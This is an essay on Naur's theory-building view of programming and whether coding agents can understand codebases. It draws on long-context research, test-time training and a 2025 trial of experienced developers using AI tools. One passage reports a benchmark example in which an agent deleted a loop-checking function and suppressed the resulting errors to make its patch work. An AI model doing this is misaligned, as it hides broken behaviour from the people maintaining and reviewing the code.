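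Two anecdotes are weak evidence for a strong conclusion, and the compiler story doesn't quite support it, because group B's documentation did describe the facilities that group B overlooked. In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics reads this as a problem of salience, meaning that group B had the same information as group A but didn't know which parts mattered for the job. If so, better pointers to those parts might have prevented some of group B's mistakes. Group B's members were also competent, so an agent that patches around a design is doing no worse than competent human newcomers, though the fair comparison for Naur's purposes is with group A.

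### Faces, tunes and the taste of wine

To change a program well, a programmer has to judge how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur's argument depends mainly on his premise that nobody can reduce such judgements to stated criteria, any more than people can state what makes two faces, tunes or wines alike.

Suppose the online shop wants to catch customers who pay twice by accident, and somebody writes down what counts as a repeat:

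```
def is_repeat(first, second):
    return (first.card == second.card
            and first.amount == second.amount
            and second.time - first.time < 60)
```

This rule wrongly blocks a customer who buys two identical gift cards within a minute. It misses a customer who gives up waiting and pays again after lunch. Adding conditions would fix these two cases but get others wrong. The shop could instead create one identifier each time a customer opens the checkout page, but that relies on someone's judgment that one checkout is one purchase. When the colleague asks for subscriptions next month, someone will have to judge whether a monthly renewal is more like a retry or a new purchase.

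These judgements are largely about people. Whether two payments are the same purchase depends on what the customer meant to do. The identifier sits inside `charge` because of what its author assumed, and perhaps because of an alternative she tried and abandoned. As codepoetics points out, Naur barely mentions users, and demands for change seem to arise in his essay without anyone making them. But a programmer can't explain how a program relates to the world, or why it is the way it is, without knowing a good deal about its users and authors.

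Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that we know more than we can tell.

### The case that language models can't have a theory

In *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building"*, a programmer who writes online as Dave (2025) makes the most sweeping version of the case. He argues that people develop theories by doing the work, whereas language models only take in what the work produced. He borrows an analogy from Ryle, in which a farmer can stroll along a path he has made, but he made it by digging and hauling gravel, and nobody learns to make paths by strolling. Similarly, a model that trains on finished programs never does the work that gave the programmers their theory. Dave calls the model's apparent ability to explain a program an illusion.

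Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue more carefully that language models cannot access conversations within closed groups of experts, or at least do not at present. They draw on a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper in their field. The physicists relied mostly on tacit knowledge that had grown out of such conversations, many of them spoken. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Collins and Thorne also claim that models have improved largely because people have written down more of what they used to say.

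Software teams have conversations like this too. If the shop's developers agreed over lunch never to retry bank transfers, an agent can't find that agreement in the project. This objection is much harder to dismiss than Dave's, but it concerns a model's access to information rather than its ability to use it. A new employee who missed the lunch wouldn't know about the agreement either, though she could ask.

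In August 2025 Conrad Irwin of Zed, which makes a code editor, raised a different objection in *Why LLMs Can't Build Software*. He describes a loop in which good engineers form a mental model of the requirements, write code, form a mental model of what the code actually does, and look for differences between the two models. A programmer would catch the double charge in the payment example by making this comparison.

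Irwin claimed that language models can't do this beyond a certain level of complexity. They treat their code as correct, and when a test fails they have to guess whether the code or the test is wrong. He blamed their weakness at noticing missing information, their bias toward recent text and their tendency to invent details, but hoped these problems were "not insurmountable". Drawing on the essay, Nielsen writes in *Just a Little More Context Bro, I Promise, and It'll Fix Everything* that people revise or simplify their mental models until a solution appears, but when they use a language model they keep giving it more text.

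Some models have trouble keeping track of how a codebase fits together. In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) let agents explore generated projects of about 30 files, with a budget of 20 actions. After every three actions, the agent had to write out a map of how the parts depended on each other. Each map's score, from 0 to 1, fell for missing or wrong connections. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.66, against 0.58 for the best simple rule-based program. Gemini 2.5 Pro had built a partial map by its ninth action and then dropped 12 correct connections in a single update, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash never dropped any.

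Sapunov calls these results preliminary because each model had only one run on each of three projects, and a written map may omit information the model has. Still, if one model loses half its map and a smaller one from the same family keeps everything, the loss can't be a limitation of language models in general. Sapunov tested only how well agents model the code. Irwin's engineer also needs a model of the requirements, and the maps don't measure how well an agent compares the two.

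### Why the argument from principle fails

In the discussion *Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and LLMs replacing human programmers*, a commenter called n4r9 asked a question that applies to Dave's charge of illusion: how do we know it isn't also an illusion when people appear to have a theory? We judge colleagues by whether they can explain the code, answer questions about it and change it sensibly, which are also the signs of a theory that Naur took from Ryle. If an agent does these things reliably, Dave needs a further test that people pass and agents fail, and he doesn't offer one.

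The claim that models don't do the work of building a theory was more plausible when they only completed text. A coding agent runs the program and, if it fails, changes something and tries again. It isn't obvious why this shouldn't count as doing that work.

Naur's premise about similarity also counts less against language models than it seems to, because it only rules out stating the criteria in words. In the 1980s many AI researchers tried to state such criteria by interviewing experts and encoding their knowledge as if-then rules. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, recounts how these expert systems succeeded in some narrow areas but failed as a general approach. Training a language model doesn't require anyone to state criteria, because it adjusts the model's weights until the outputs are good. Naur gave recognising faces as one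 example of a skill that can't be reduced to rules, and software now does it well.

Cheng goes further and claims to prove that no set of readable rules could capture what makes these models valuable. He argues that any complete set would amount to an expert system, and that expert systems are weaker than language models. This doesn't follow, because the failure of the expert systems people have built is little evidence about all the ones they could have built. The reply to Naur needs only the weaker claim that a machine can learn a judgement nobody has spelled out.

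Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. On his definition, a system has tacit knowledge when it represents rules implicitly and those rules affect its behaviour. Models may well have such knowledge of grammar, but that doesn't settle whether they can have the understanding Naur described, because he denied that a programmer's judgement rests on rules of any kind.

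Naur's argument also has a gap. He concludes that nobody can convey the theory in writing because nobody can state the criteria, but documents can also contain examples. A reader who studies a hundred past changes, each with the reviewer's reasons for accepting or rejecting it, might learn to recognise a good change without a definition. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes well-written prose as a highly effective way to convey a program's theory.

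### Goedecke: agents build theories and lose them

In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building* (2026), the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts most of Naur's essay but still thinks agents can have theories. His first reason is that agents make working changes to codebases, which seems to require some theory, although he concedes that they might be matching patterns from their training data or building small local theories that would not combine well. His better reason is that anyone can watch agents build theories by reading their logs, in which they guess how the system works, test the guess and adjust it. He often races agents to find a bug and sometimes loses, and he refuses to believe that anyone could debug a million lines of code without building a theory.

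Goedecke has some sympathy for the metaphysical view that only a human mind can have a theory. But if a model tests hypotheses and answers questions about the system correctly, he doesn't much care whether its theory is "real" or a synthetic equivalent. He leaves open whether agents can do this for every codebase. They do well on common kinds of program, but he can believe that they struggle with very strange ones.

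Goedecke says the big problem is that agents can't keep a theory from one session to the next. Naur thought a team in that position should probably throw the code away, and agents are always in that position. Goedecke thinks Naur overstated the difficulty, at least for large programs, but he calls it a minor miracle that agents do as well as they do. He expects the next big advance to be a way for agents to keep a theory longer, perhaps by changing their own weights or having contexts long enough for weeks of work.

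He also says that engineers who use agents build less detailed theories of their own. He doesn't think this is a disaster, since every programmer already works without a detailed understanding of something, such as the operating system. He still relies on his own theory to filter what agents produce. He runs two or three at once and rejects about 80% of their output at a glance because it doesn't fit that theory. After careful review, he keeps about half of the rest.

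Those figures support his diagnosis less well than he suggests. He rejects the work of agents that have just read the code and formed hypotheses about it, so forgetting an earlier session can explain only part of the failure. Some of these agents must have built a wrong theory, or one that left out things Goedecke knew.

### What agents do with code they have read

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment close to Naur's compiler case. Agents worked on 75 chains of five tasks in established Python libraries. Each task started a fresh session, but the code from earlier tasks stayed in the project. The instructions listed the functions the agent had already written and encouraged it to use them.

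Like group B, these agents built their own versions of facilities they had already seen. They opened nearly all of the relevant functions they had written earlier, but the share they used fell from 84% in the second task to 69% in the fifth. By the end, about half of the chains contained a rewritten copy of existing code, while the share of tests passed barely changed.

Ma and colleagues then varied what one model, Qwen3.7-plus, was told about its earlier work. It reused 30% of its own relevant functions with no information, 68% with the short list, and 29% with the complete source code of everything it had written. The list came with encouragement to reuse and the source code didn't, which may explain some of the difference. But giving the model the full text of its earlier work did not increase reuse, which counts against the idea that agents only need to remember more.

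The agent in these tests did not have to guess at past human decisions behind the code. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at unwritten conventions in real projects. In one task, an agent had to write a function that sets up a search engine. The function also had to register the engine's language model in a shared directory, where other parts of the program look for it, but this requirement was not documented. The agent's version ran without errors but failed every test, and nothing in its written reasoning suggested that it thought anything was missing.

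An agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19% of such tasks. When Jiang and colleagues gave it all the code the solution depended on, its success rate rose by only about a fifth. They then had the agent practise by rewriting functions whose code they had removed, comparing its versions with the originals, and writing notes on its mistakes. Later, whenever the agent opened a piece of code, the tooling showed it the notes about that code. This raised its success rate to 32%, and the same method raised GPT-5.5's from 16% to 43%.

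Naur would have recognised the value of practice, but he would not have expected its lessons to fit into notes. Practice may also matter less than Jiang and colleagues suggest. When they made the notes from the source code alone, without practice, the agent still solved 27% of the tasks and most of the improvement remained. The agent seems to have gained a lot from seeing the right remark at the right moment, which fits codepoetics's reading of the compiler story.

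Naur's prediction about decay is harder to test. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) gives examples of the kind of patch he feared. In one, an agent dealing with `break` statements, which are only valid inside loops, deleted the function that checked for a loop and suppressed the resulting errors everywhere. But these selected cases don't show how much harm such patches do to later work.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured this by giving agents the same task twice, once after developers had made the earlier changes and once after the agent had made them. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own changes. Most of this drop came from earlier tests that the agent's code already failed. When the inherited code passed all of those tests and had not already solved the next task,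 agents did about as well as they did on the developers' code. That counts against the idea that every change made without the original theory spoils a program. However, each sequence had only three tasks and half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines, whereas the compiler Naur described took up to ten years to decay.

Naur's advice against reviving dead programs also looks weaker now. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Paul Dix on a case in which AI wrote a million lines of code and refined them over a couple of months into reliable software that runs on millions of developers' machines. The AI was moving an existing program to another language, so it could check its work against the original. Getting the behaviour right therefore didn't require knowing why anyone had chosen it.

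### What remains of the argument

Nothing in Naur's premise shows that a language model can't have a program theory. A weaker form of his claim about documents holds up better. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues the opposite of that claim. Because agents remember nothing between sessions, it says, the theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in the code, where people can inspect and run it. That is largely right for what a program does. But the line that creates `request_id` looks the same whether its author considered retries and rejected them or never thought of them. If nobody wrote down which it was, an agent has to guess or ask.

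Goedecke's version describes today's agents best, but it should add that between sessions they lose their sense of what matters in the code along with the facts, and don't reliably regain it by rereading. Better tooling or training could remove this limit, because it comes from current systems and not from what a theory is. But even an agent that remembered every session would still need someone to tell it what the team had agreed outside those sessions.

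## Whether a long context window can replace months on the job

A programmer who joins the online shop needs months to learn its code well, while a coding agent can read much of it in minutes. If most of what she learns in those months is in the files, a large enough context window could give an agent the same knowledge on its first day. The model's fixed weights would then hardly matter.

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for something close to the idea that a long context window can replace months on the job. The interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, was not convinced.

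### The exchange between Amodei and Patel

Patel's video editors learn over several months what his audience likes and which trade-offs he prefers, and he wanted to know when a model could learn this on the job. He had tried language models on small tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. They did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, but he still hired people because he had no way to help a model improve as he could with an employee.

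Amodei replied that a lack of learning on the job isn't what holds coding agents back. He said that unfamiliarity with the codebase is not high on the list of complaints he sees about Claude Code. Patel suggested that programming is an unusual case, since the codebase acts as an "external scaffold of memory" that other jobs may not have. Amodei took this as support for his view, saying that a new employee might need six months to understand the codebase, while the model "just did it in the context".

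They agree that the code contains much of what a programmer needs to know. But Amodei explicitly set aside whether anyone had written the information down or made it available, and a model's ability to understand colleagues depends mostly on that.

He was more guarded about learning in general. He said that a model's learning from its context is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", and that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. He expected this, together with the broad knowledge models get from training, to be enough for most of the economic value. He also thought there was a good chance that researchers would solve continual learning within a year or two, possibly just by making context windows longer.

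Patel pointed out that context windows had stopped growing quickly after 2023, and that people notice models getting worse at considering everything when the context is very long. He thought six months of experience might need 10 million or 100 million tokens. Amodei called this an engineering problem rather than a research problem. He said quality may drop if a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones, and that the remedy is to train on longer contexts.

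Amodei has a commercial interest in this answer because Anthropic sells Claude Code, charges developers by the token, and profits if customers believe that giving a model more text can replace experience. He also sees more of how people use coding agents than almost anyone else. But complaints are weak evidence here. A developer whose agent breaks an unwritten rule will probably complain about the broken rule, not about the agent's lack of a year at the company. Patel was wary of developers' impressions for another reason, and cited a trial in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but worked more slowly.

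### How much work fits in a million tokens

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has made two estimates of how much working experience a context window can hold. They differ enormously because they count different things.

The first assumes that the model gets a recording of everything on the worker's screen. At two images a second and 250 tokens an image, the recording uses 500 tokens a second, so a million tokens cover about 33 minutes.

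The second counts only words. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day, or about three research papers, and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech. At 125 words a minute, the thinking comes to 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. The total is 90,000 tokens, which Epoch AI rounds up to 100,000. At this rate, a person gets through a million tokens in ten days.

Six months of work, taken as 125 days of eight hours, would then need:

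| | Screen recording | Reading and thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per working day | 14.4 million | 100,000 |
| Tokens for six months | 1.8 billion | 12.5 million |
| Windows of a million tokens | 1,800 | 12 or 13 |

(Epoch AI's own totals assume less rest. It says that 10 billion tokens would cover eight months of computer use, which is true of a recording that never stops. With eight-hour days, they would last nearly three years.)

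For programming, the second estimate is probably closer, because a programmer's screen usually changes little from one image to the next and an agent can read its text directly. But 100,000 tokens a day may be too low, since people often think faster than they talk. So Patel's guess of at least 10 million tokens for six months looks reasonable, and Amodei's "days of human learning" is about right for one million.

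Even the code may not fit in the context window. The average project in SWE-bench has 438,000 lines, which would be over four million tokens at roughly ten tokens a line. An agent working on a project of that size searches for the parts that look relevant and reads those, rather than reading the whole codebase into its context as Amodei described.

On the other hand, programmers don't remember 12.5 million tokens after six months. They forget nearly all the words but keep some lessons, many of which could fit in a text file of far less than a million tokens. Choosing those lessons is difficult because nobody knows in advance which remarks will matter. Epoch AI accepts that summaries lose some of what people know about how to do a job, but it expects much larger windows to leave room for more detailed summaries. It also suggests letting a model use idle time to connect new information with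 what it already has.

### Why long contexts cost so much

For every token it reads, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value in each layer. These are lists of numbers. The query works roughly like a search request, the key like the label on a folder, and the value like the folder's contents. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query, q, with the key k of every token so far, and then mixes the values v according to how well the keys match:

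```
weight of token i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / (sum over all j of exp(q · k_j / √d))
output            = sum over all i of (weight of token i) × v_i
```

Here d is the number of entries in a key. This operation, called attention, lets a model connect a line of code with a remark from half a million tokens earlier.

The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length of the context. Each time a layer does this, it makes about five billion comparisons for 100,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million.

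The model must also keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens, in what engineers call the KV cache. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) gives the dimensions of a research model with three billion weights. It has 32 layers, and each key and value contains 2,560 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes up

```
2 × 32 × 2,560 × 2 bytes ≈ 328 kilobytes
```

A million tokens would need 328 gigabytes, over 50 times as much as the model's weights. This is the storage problem Amodei was referring to. Commercial models are much larger, but many reduce the cache by sharing or compressing keys and values, so their memory use can't be inferred directly from this example. The hardware also has to reread the cache for every token the model writes, so long contexts slow the model down as well as taking up memory.

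The price customers pay reflects some of the cost. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's model at $10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 272,000 tokens, and $20 for longer prompts. Rereading input that is still cached from an earlier request costs a tenth as much. But an agent sends its whole history with every tool call. With a history of 900,000 tokens, rereading alone would cost $1.80 per call, or $360 for 200 calls. Prices vary a lot, however. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists cached reads at $0.20 per million tokens, which would bring the 200 calls down to $36.

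These costs help explain why windows have stopped growing. Patel recalled that they grew from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 in 2020 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, and Epoch AI put the growth rate at 30 times a year. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro already accepted a million tokens in 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 offer about the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives one million. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but didn't release it because of the cost. Amodei may be right that lengthening the window is only an engineering problem, but no one has yet built a window that holds six months of work.

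### Finding one fact and combining many

A million-token window is useful only if the model can use what is in it. Early long-context models often overlooked facts in the middle of their input, but current models rarely do. In MRCR, a common test, the model must pick out the right one of several nearly identical passages in a long text. On inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens, GPT-6 Astra raised the score from 73.8% to 96.3%, according to CometAPI, which resells access to models.

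This improvement came quickly. In May 2026, *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 26 models at eight input lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. On the hardest version of MRCR, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0 out of 100 for lengths up to 128,000 tokens but 49.7 over the whole range, which works out at about 45 for the longer inputs. Some other models had context windows too small for the longest texts, so Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of those texts. Part of those models' decline is therefore due to the missing text.

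Two of their results support Amodei. Many of the models' scores fell less on questions and repairs involving large codebases than on finding passages in ordinary text. Some models were also very good at learning to sort items into categories from labelled examples in the prompt, although the 26 models differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 98.3 over the whole range and GPT-5.2 averaged 98.0, so the best models clearly can learn from a long context.

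Learning categories from clearly labelled examples is much easier than learning how a colleague thinks. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three ways of using a long input. Recall means finding a fact that the text states. State tracking means working out how things stand after a long series of changes. Pattern learning means inferring a tendency, such as what a person is likely to prefer, from many observations.

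The state-tracking tasks include a version of the cup game with 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. In another task, the model gets some files from a real project and a series of changes to them, and must write out a few lines as they read after the changes. One pattern-learning task simulates the chair of a scientific conference, who ranks papers by novelty, soundness and three other qualities. The model sees the chair's past rankings but not the weight of each quality, and must rank new papers as the chair would. This is quite close to learning what a code reviewer cares about.

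At 512,000 tokens, the leading models were nearly perfect at recall, but on the cup game and two other state-tracking tasks they often did no better than simple guessing strategies, such as assuming that nothing had changed. The next table shows the average scores at two shorter lengths. A score of 1 is one standard deviation above the mean across all 30 models and all lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The guessing strategies scored between −0.40 and 0.13.

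| | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | State tracking, 128,000 tokens | Pattern learning, 8,000 tokens | Pattern learning, 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |

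The drop in state tracking matters less for a coding agent than it seems. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve these tasks with code, whereas an agent can open a file to see what it contains now. Patel's external scaffold does the tracking, but only for files. No command shows which developers have noticed Tuesday's change to `timeout`, or which of a reviewer's objections she has since withdrawn. An agent would have to work this out from messages scattered over weeks.

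The pattern-learning results count more against the idea that a long context can replace experience. At 128,000 tokens a model has about 16 times as much evidence as at 8,000, so it should do better, but only GPT-5.6 Terra did. If an agent learned from a reviewer's comments this way, six months of comments would help it no more than the first few weeks of them. Still, the average may exaggerate the problem, since half of the pattern-learning tasks are forecasts of markets or world events, where more examples may not help much.

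Yen and colleagues describe an error by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. It saw two examples in which the answer happened to be the last number in the data, concluded that this was always so, and ignored the rest of its input. An agent could easily make a similar error about a person, deciding after two rejected changes that a reviewer dislikes retries.

*LEAPS* doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, the Claude Fable models or Gemini 4. Recall improved so much within 2026 that these other abilities may have improved too. However, *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (July 2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several of the models it tested handled the basic tasks quite well at around 128,000 tokens, but all of them did much worse on harder tasks of the same length, so length can't have been the only cause.

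Amodei's remedy, training on longer contexts, may also have a drawback. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compares long-context and short-context versions of Phi-3 and OLMo 3 models. The long-context versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. In separate experiments, models also got worse once the training texts passed a certain length, and this happened with larger models too. These are small open models, and a company with more data and computing power might avoid the trade-off. But the result makes it harder to treat this as only an engineering problem.

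### The frozen-weights objection

Patel had made his main objection eight months before the interview, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise, and that language models don't get better over time in this way.

Patel compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When the first student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails too, the teacher improves the notes for a third student. Patel thought no child would ever learn this way, however good the notes became.

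The analogy works better for music than for programming, because written instructions can't train a student's lips and fingers but can include a rule against charging a customer twice. Patel conceded that summaries would work better in software, which is largely text, but he wrote in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that he had seen them fail there too. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard on, because the compaction summary had left out the reason for it.

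Patel also noticed that models do learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first suggestions were bad, and he replaced them with his own paragraphs. After about four paragraphs the suggestions became good, but the model lost this feel for his style when the session ended. So a model with frozen weights can still adapt to a person, but whatever it learns must stay in the context or be added back later as text. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of what the model learned is lost in that process.

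A model may lose little by working in a short context when it only has to finish a single task. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when the tooling compacts their context frequently. On long software tasks, performance did not collapse even when the model took at most one action before starting a new context. Short contexts are also cheaper to run, by up to seven times on the leading open models. If these results hold up, an agent doesn't need a huge window just because a job takes many steps.

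Patel's lost optimisation is a different case. During a task, the model knows the goal and can judge what the summary should keep. But a summary that served that task perfectly can be useless a month later, when somebody asks for something else that depends on a detail that seemed irrelevant at the time.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context once its window fills, whereas earlier models relied on compaction. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" and uses its own notes to improve its work. Even the later Fable 5.1 has a window of one million tokens, so an agent can work across millions only by condensing or setting aside some of what it has read. It is a separate question whether such notes can carry an understanding of people from one session to the next.

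Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that training could resemble human learning more closely than the essay allowed. He argued that people on the job mostly notice when something went well or badly and then adjust, and that an AI could do the same through reinforcement learning. He thought current models were worse at this because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each experience, but he saw both as differences of degree. He also doubted that learning on the job was the main limit on coding agents, which at the time could not match what a human engineer does in three hours. He was largely right to doubt this, since agents have become far more capable without continual learning.

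The two sides' estimates of when this will change differ by a few years. In the 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any office job as easily as a person. In the interview, Amodei guessed one to three years.

### Changing the weights during use

Some researchers want to remove the restriction itself by letting a model change some of its weights while it reads. Most of this work is called test-time training. *Select-TTT* (2026) traces the idea to the early 1990s, when researchers proposed "fast weights" that a network would update as it ran and use as memory.

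Next-token prediction provides a convenient signal for such updates. In training, a model predicts the next token, compares its prediction with the real one, and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) points out that a model can do the same with every token of a prompt. If the model reads the shop's code and gives the name `request_id` a low probability, it can adjust its weights to make that name more likely next time. The weights then store part of what the model has read, so it no longer depends entirely on the KV cache.

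TTT-E2E, a method that Tandon and colleagues published in 2025, shows how much memory could be saved. It uses the three-billion-weight model from the memory calculation above. The model keeps the keys and values of only the last 8,000 tokens or so, and after every 1,000 tokens it updates some of the weights in the last eight of its 32 layers. These weights take up about 1.4 gigabytes, as much as the keys and values of roughly 4,200 tokens, but they stay the same size however much the model reads. After a million tokens, the model would need about 4 gigabytes for these weights and the recent keys and values, while an ordinary cache would need 328 gigabytes.

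1.4 gigabytes can't hold everything that 328 can, so the model has to learn what to keep. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, which appeared in November 2026, casts some doubt on how well TTT-E2E does this. It tested how well the model predicted text while everything still fitted in the 8,000-token cache. The model did better than an ordinary transformer, but its advantage was there before the first update and didn't increase as it read more, so the updates can't have caused it. They may still help with longer texts, which is what Tandon and colleagues designed them for. The sleep method that the paper proposes does benefit from the accumulated text.

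Other recent work has reduced the computation these updates need or targeted them better. *EASE-TTT* (2026) explains that updating all the weights takes a lot of computation because each update can alter the keys and values of the whole text, which the model then has to recompute. Updating only the weights that produce queries avoids this, since the model searches the same stored keys and values differently. But this doesn't tell the model which parts of the text matter, so both *EASE-TTT* and *Select-TTT* use the question to guide the updates. That works for a question about a long document, but it is less useful on the job, where the agent reads a discussion months before it gets the question.

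*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes models of up to 1.3 billion weights that can find, with over 90% accuracy, a password hidden in a text eight times as long as those they were trained on. That is a good result for such small models, but the task tests recall, which the leading models can already do at half a million tokens with frozen weights. Most of these experiments use models with one to four billion weights and measure how well they predict or search a single text. They don't show that a model would understand a colleague better after working with her for six months.

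Another commenter on Patel's essay, who had helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, described a simpler approach in which companies run a further round of training every week, and eventually every day, on data that includes real work. Such training could teach a model how a company tends to do things. But it would have to keep that company's habits out of the model that other customers use, probably by storing separate weights for each customer. And if the training data consists only of what people typed, the model won't learn from anything else they said or did.

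### What nobody recorded

Suppose the shop's developers decide in a meeting to change payment providers in the spring, but haven't changed any code yet. An agent asked to add retries might spend hours fitting them neatly to a system the shop is about to abandon. A programmer who had been at the meeting would write the simplest version that works until spring, or ask whether retries were worth adding at all.

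More context would help here if somebody had recorded the meeting. At 125 words a minute, an hour of talk is 7,500 words, or about 10,000 tokens. A team that spends five hours a week in meetings would produce 1.3 million tokens in six months, which is slightly more than one context window and which an agent could search easily. But many conversations leave no record, and some people speak less freely when they know they are being recorded. Epoch AI likewise says its proposal requires companies to digitise far more of their daily work and share it with the model.

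Some reasons never come up in a meeting. The payment client might contain this line:

```
MAX_ATTEMPTS = 2
```

The programmer who set the limit on payment attempts first tried three on her own computer and noticed that one bank blocked the card after the third. She changed the limit to two before saving her work to the project, so the change history has no record of the earlier number. She didn't write a comment because the matter seemed settled. An agent asked to reduce failed checkouts will see raising the limit to five as an easy improvement.

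Over several months, a new employee would have a fair chance of learning about the bank, perhaps because the author mentions it over coffee or objects when the employee proposes a higher limit. Much of what people learn in their first months comes from colleagues reacting to what they do. An agent can learn from these reactions too, if someone reviews its work and explains what is wrong.

Amodei seems to accept that reading is not enough. He said a future AI editing Patel's videos would study the earlier interviews and the history of edits, but also ask Patel and his staff questions. To understand the limit of two attempts, an agent would have to do the same, and it would need some reason to suspect that there was anything to ask about.

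## Trials with experienced developers on their own projects

The programmer who set the limit of two payment attempts knows why it isn't three. She can tell an agent about the bank or catch its mistake, but that takes time, and she might finish sooner alone. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with developers who knew their projects about that well. This is the trial that made Patel wary of developers' impressions, and it was run at METR, which also ran the maintainer study.

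### The 2025 trial

The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each contributed about 1,500 changes. The projects were well-known open-source programs with high standards for new code, and they averaged 1.1 million lines.

The developers listed 246 real bugs and features to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The developers submitted their changes for the project's usual review, made the corrections reviewers asked for, and reported how long they had spent.

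By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, so a direct comparison of average times would exaggerate the effect. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the developers' own predictions:

```
log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(predicted time without AI)
```

Here AI is 1 for tasks done with AI and 0 for the others. Because the equation uses logarithms, AI multiplies the time by e^b. The estimate of b was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer.

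The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had needed 80 minutes with it, but they had needed 119. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%. METR (2025) later wrote that the evidence for this gap between belief and measurement was stronger than the evidence for the slowdown itself, since the interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero but stays far from all the predictions.

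### What the developers knew and the tools didn't

Oddly, the tools slowed the developers down even though they could have stopped using them at any time. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five. One is the developers' optimism, which would explain why they kept using the tools. The other four would explain why the tools didn't help: the developers already knew the work well, the projects were large and complex, the tools were unreliable, and the tools lacked unwritten knowledge of the project.

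The evidence for that last cause comes from what developers reported. One said that AI often acted like a new contributor and didn't pick the right place for its edits. Another said the model didn't know what data the code would have to handle, so it couldn't know that a particular line had to stay for an odd case of backwards compatibility, where the new version must still work with something older. Like `MAX_ATTEMPTS = 2`, such a line looks pointless to anyone who doesn't know why it's there.

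For the later tasks, developers rated their expertise in that type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and could do from memory. AI did help with unfamiliar work. One developer estimated that it saved him three hours on his first attempt at Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a change.

This result is consistent with the tools lacking the developers' knowledge, but it doesn't prove that they did. A developer who can make a fix from memory in ten minutes gains little by explaining it, even to a colleague who knows the project equally well, so the result could have been the same if the tools had all the information the developers had.

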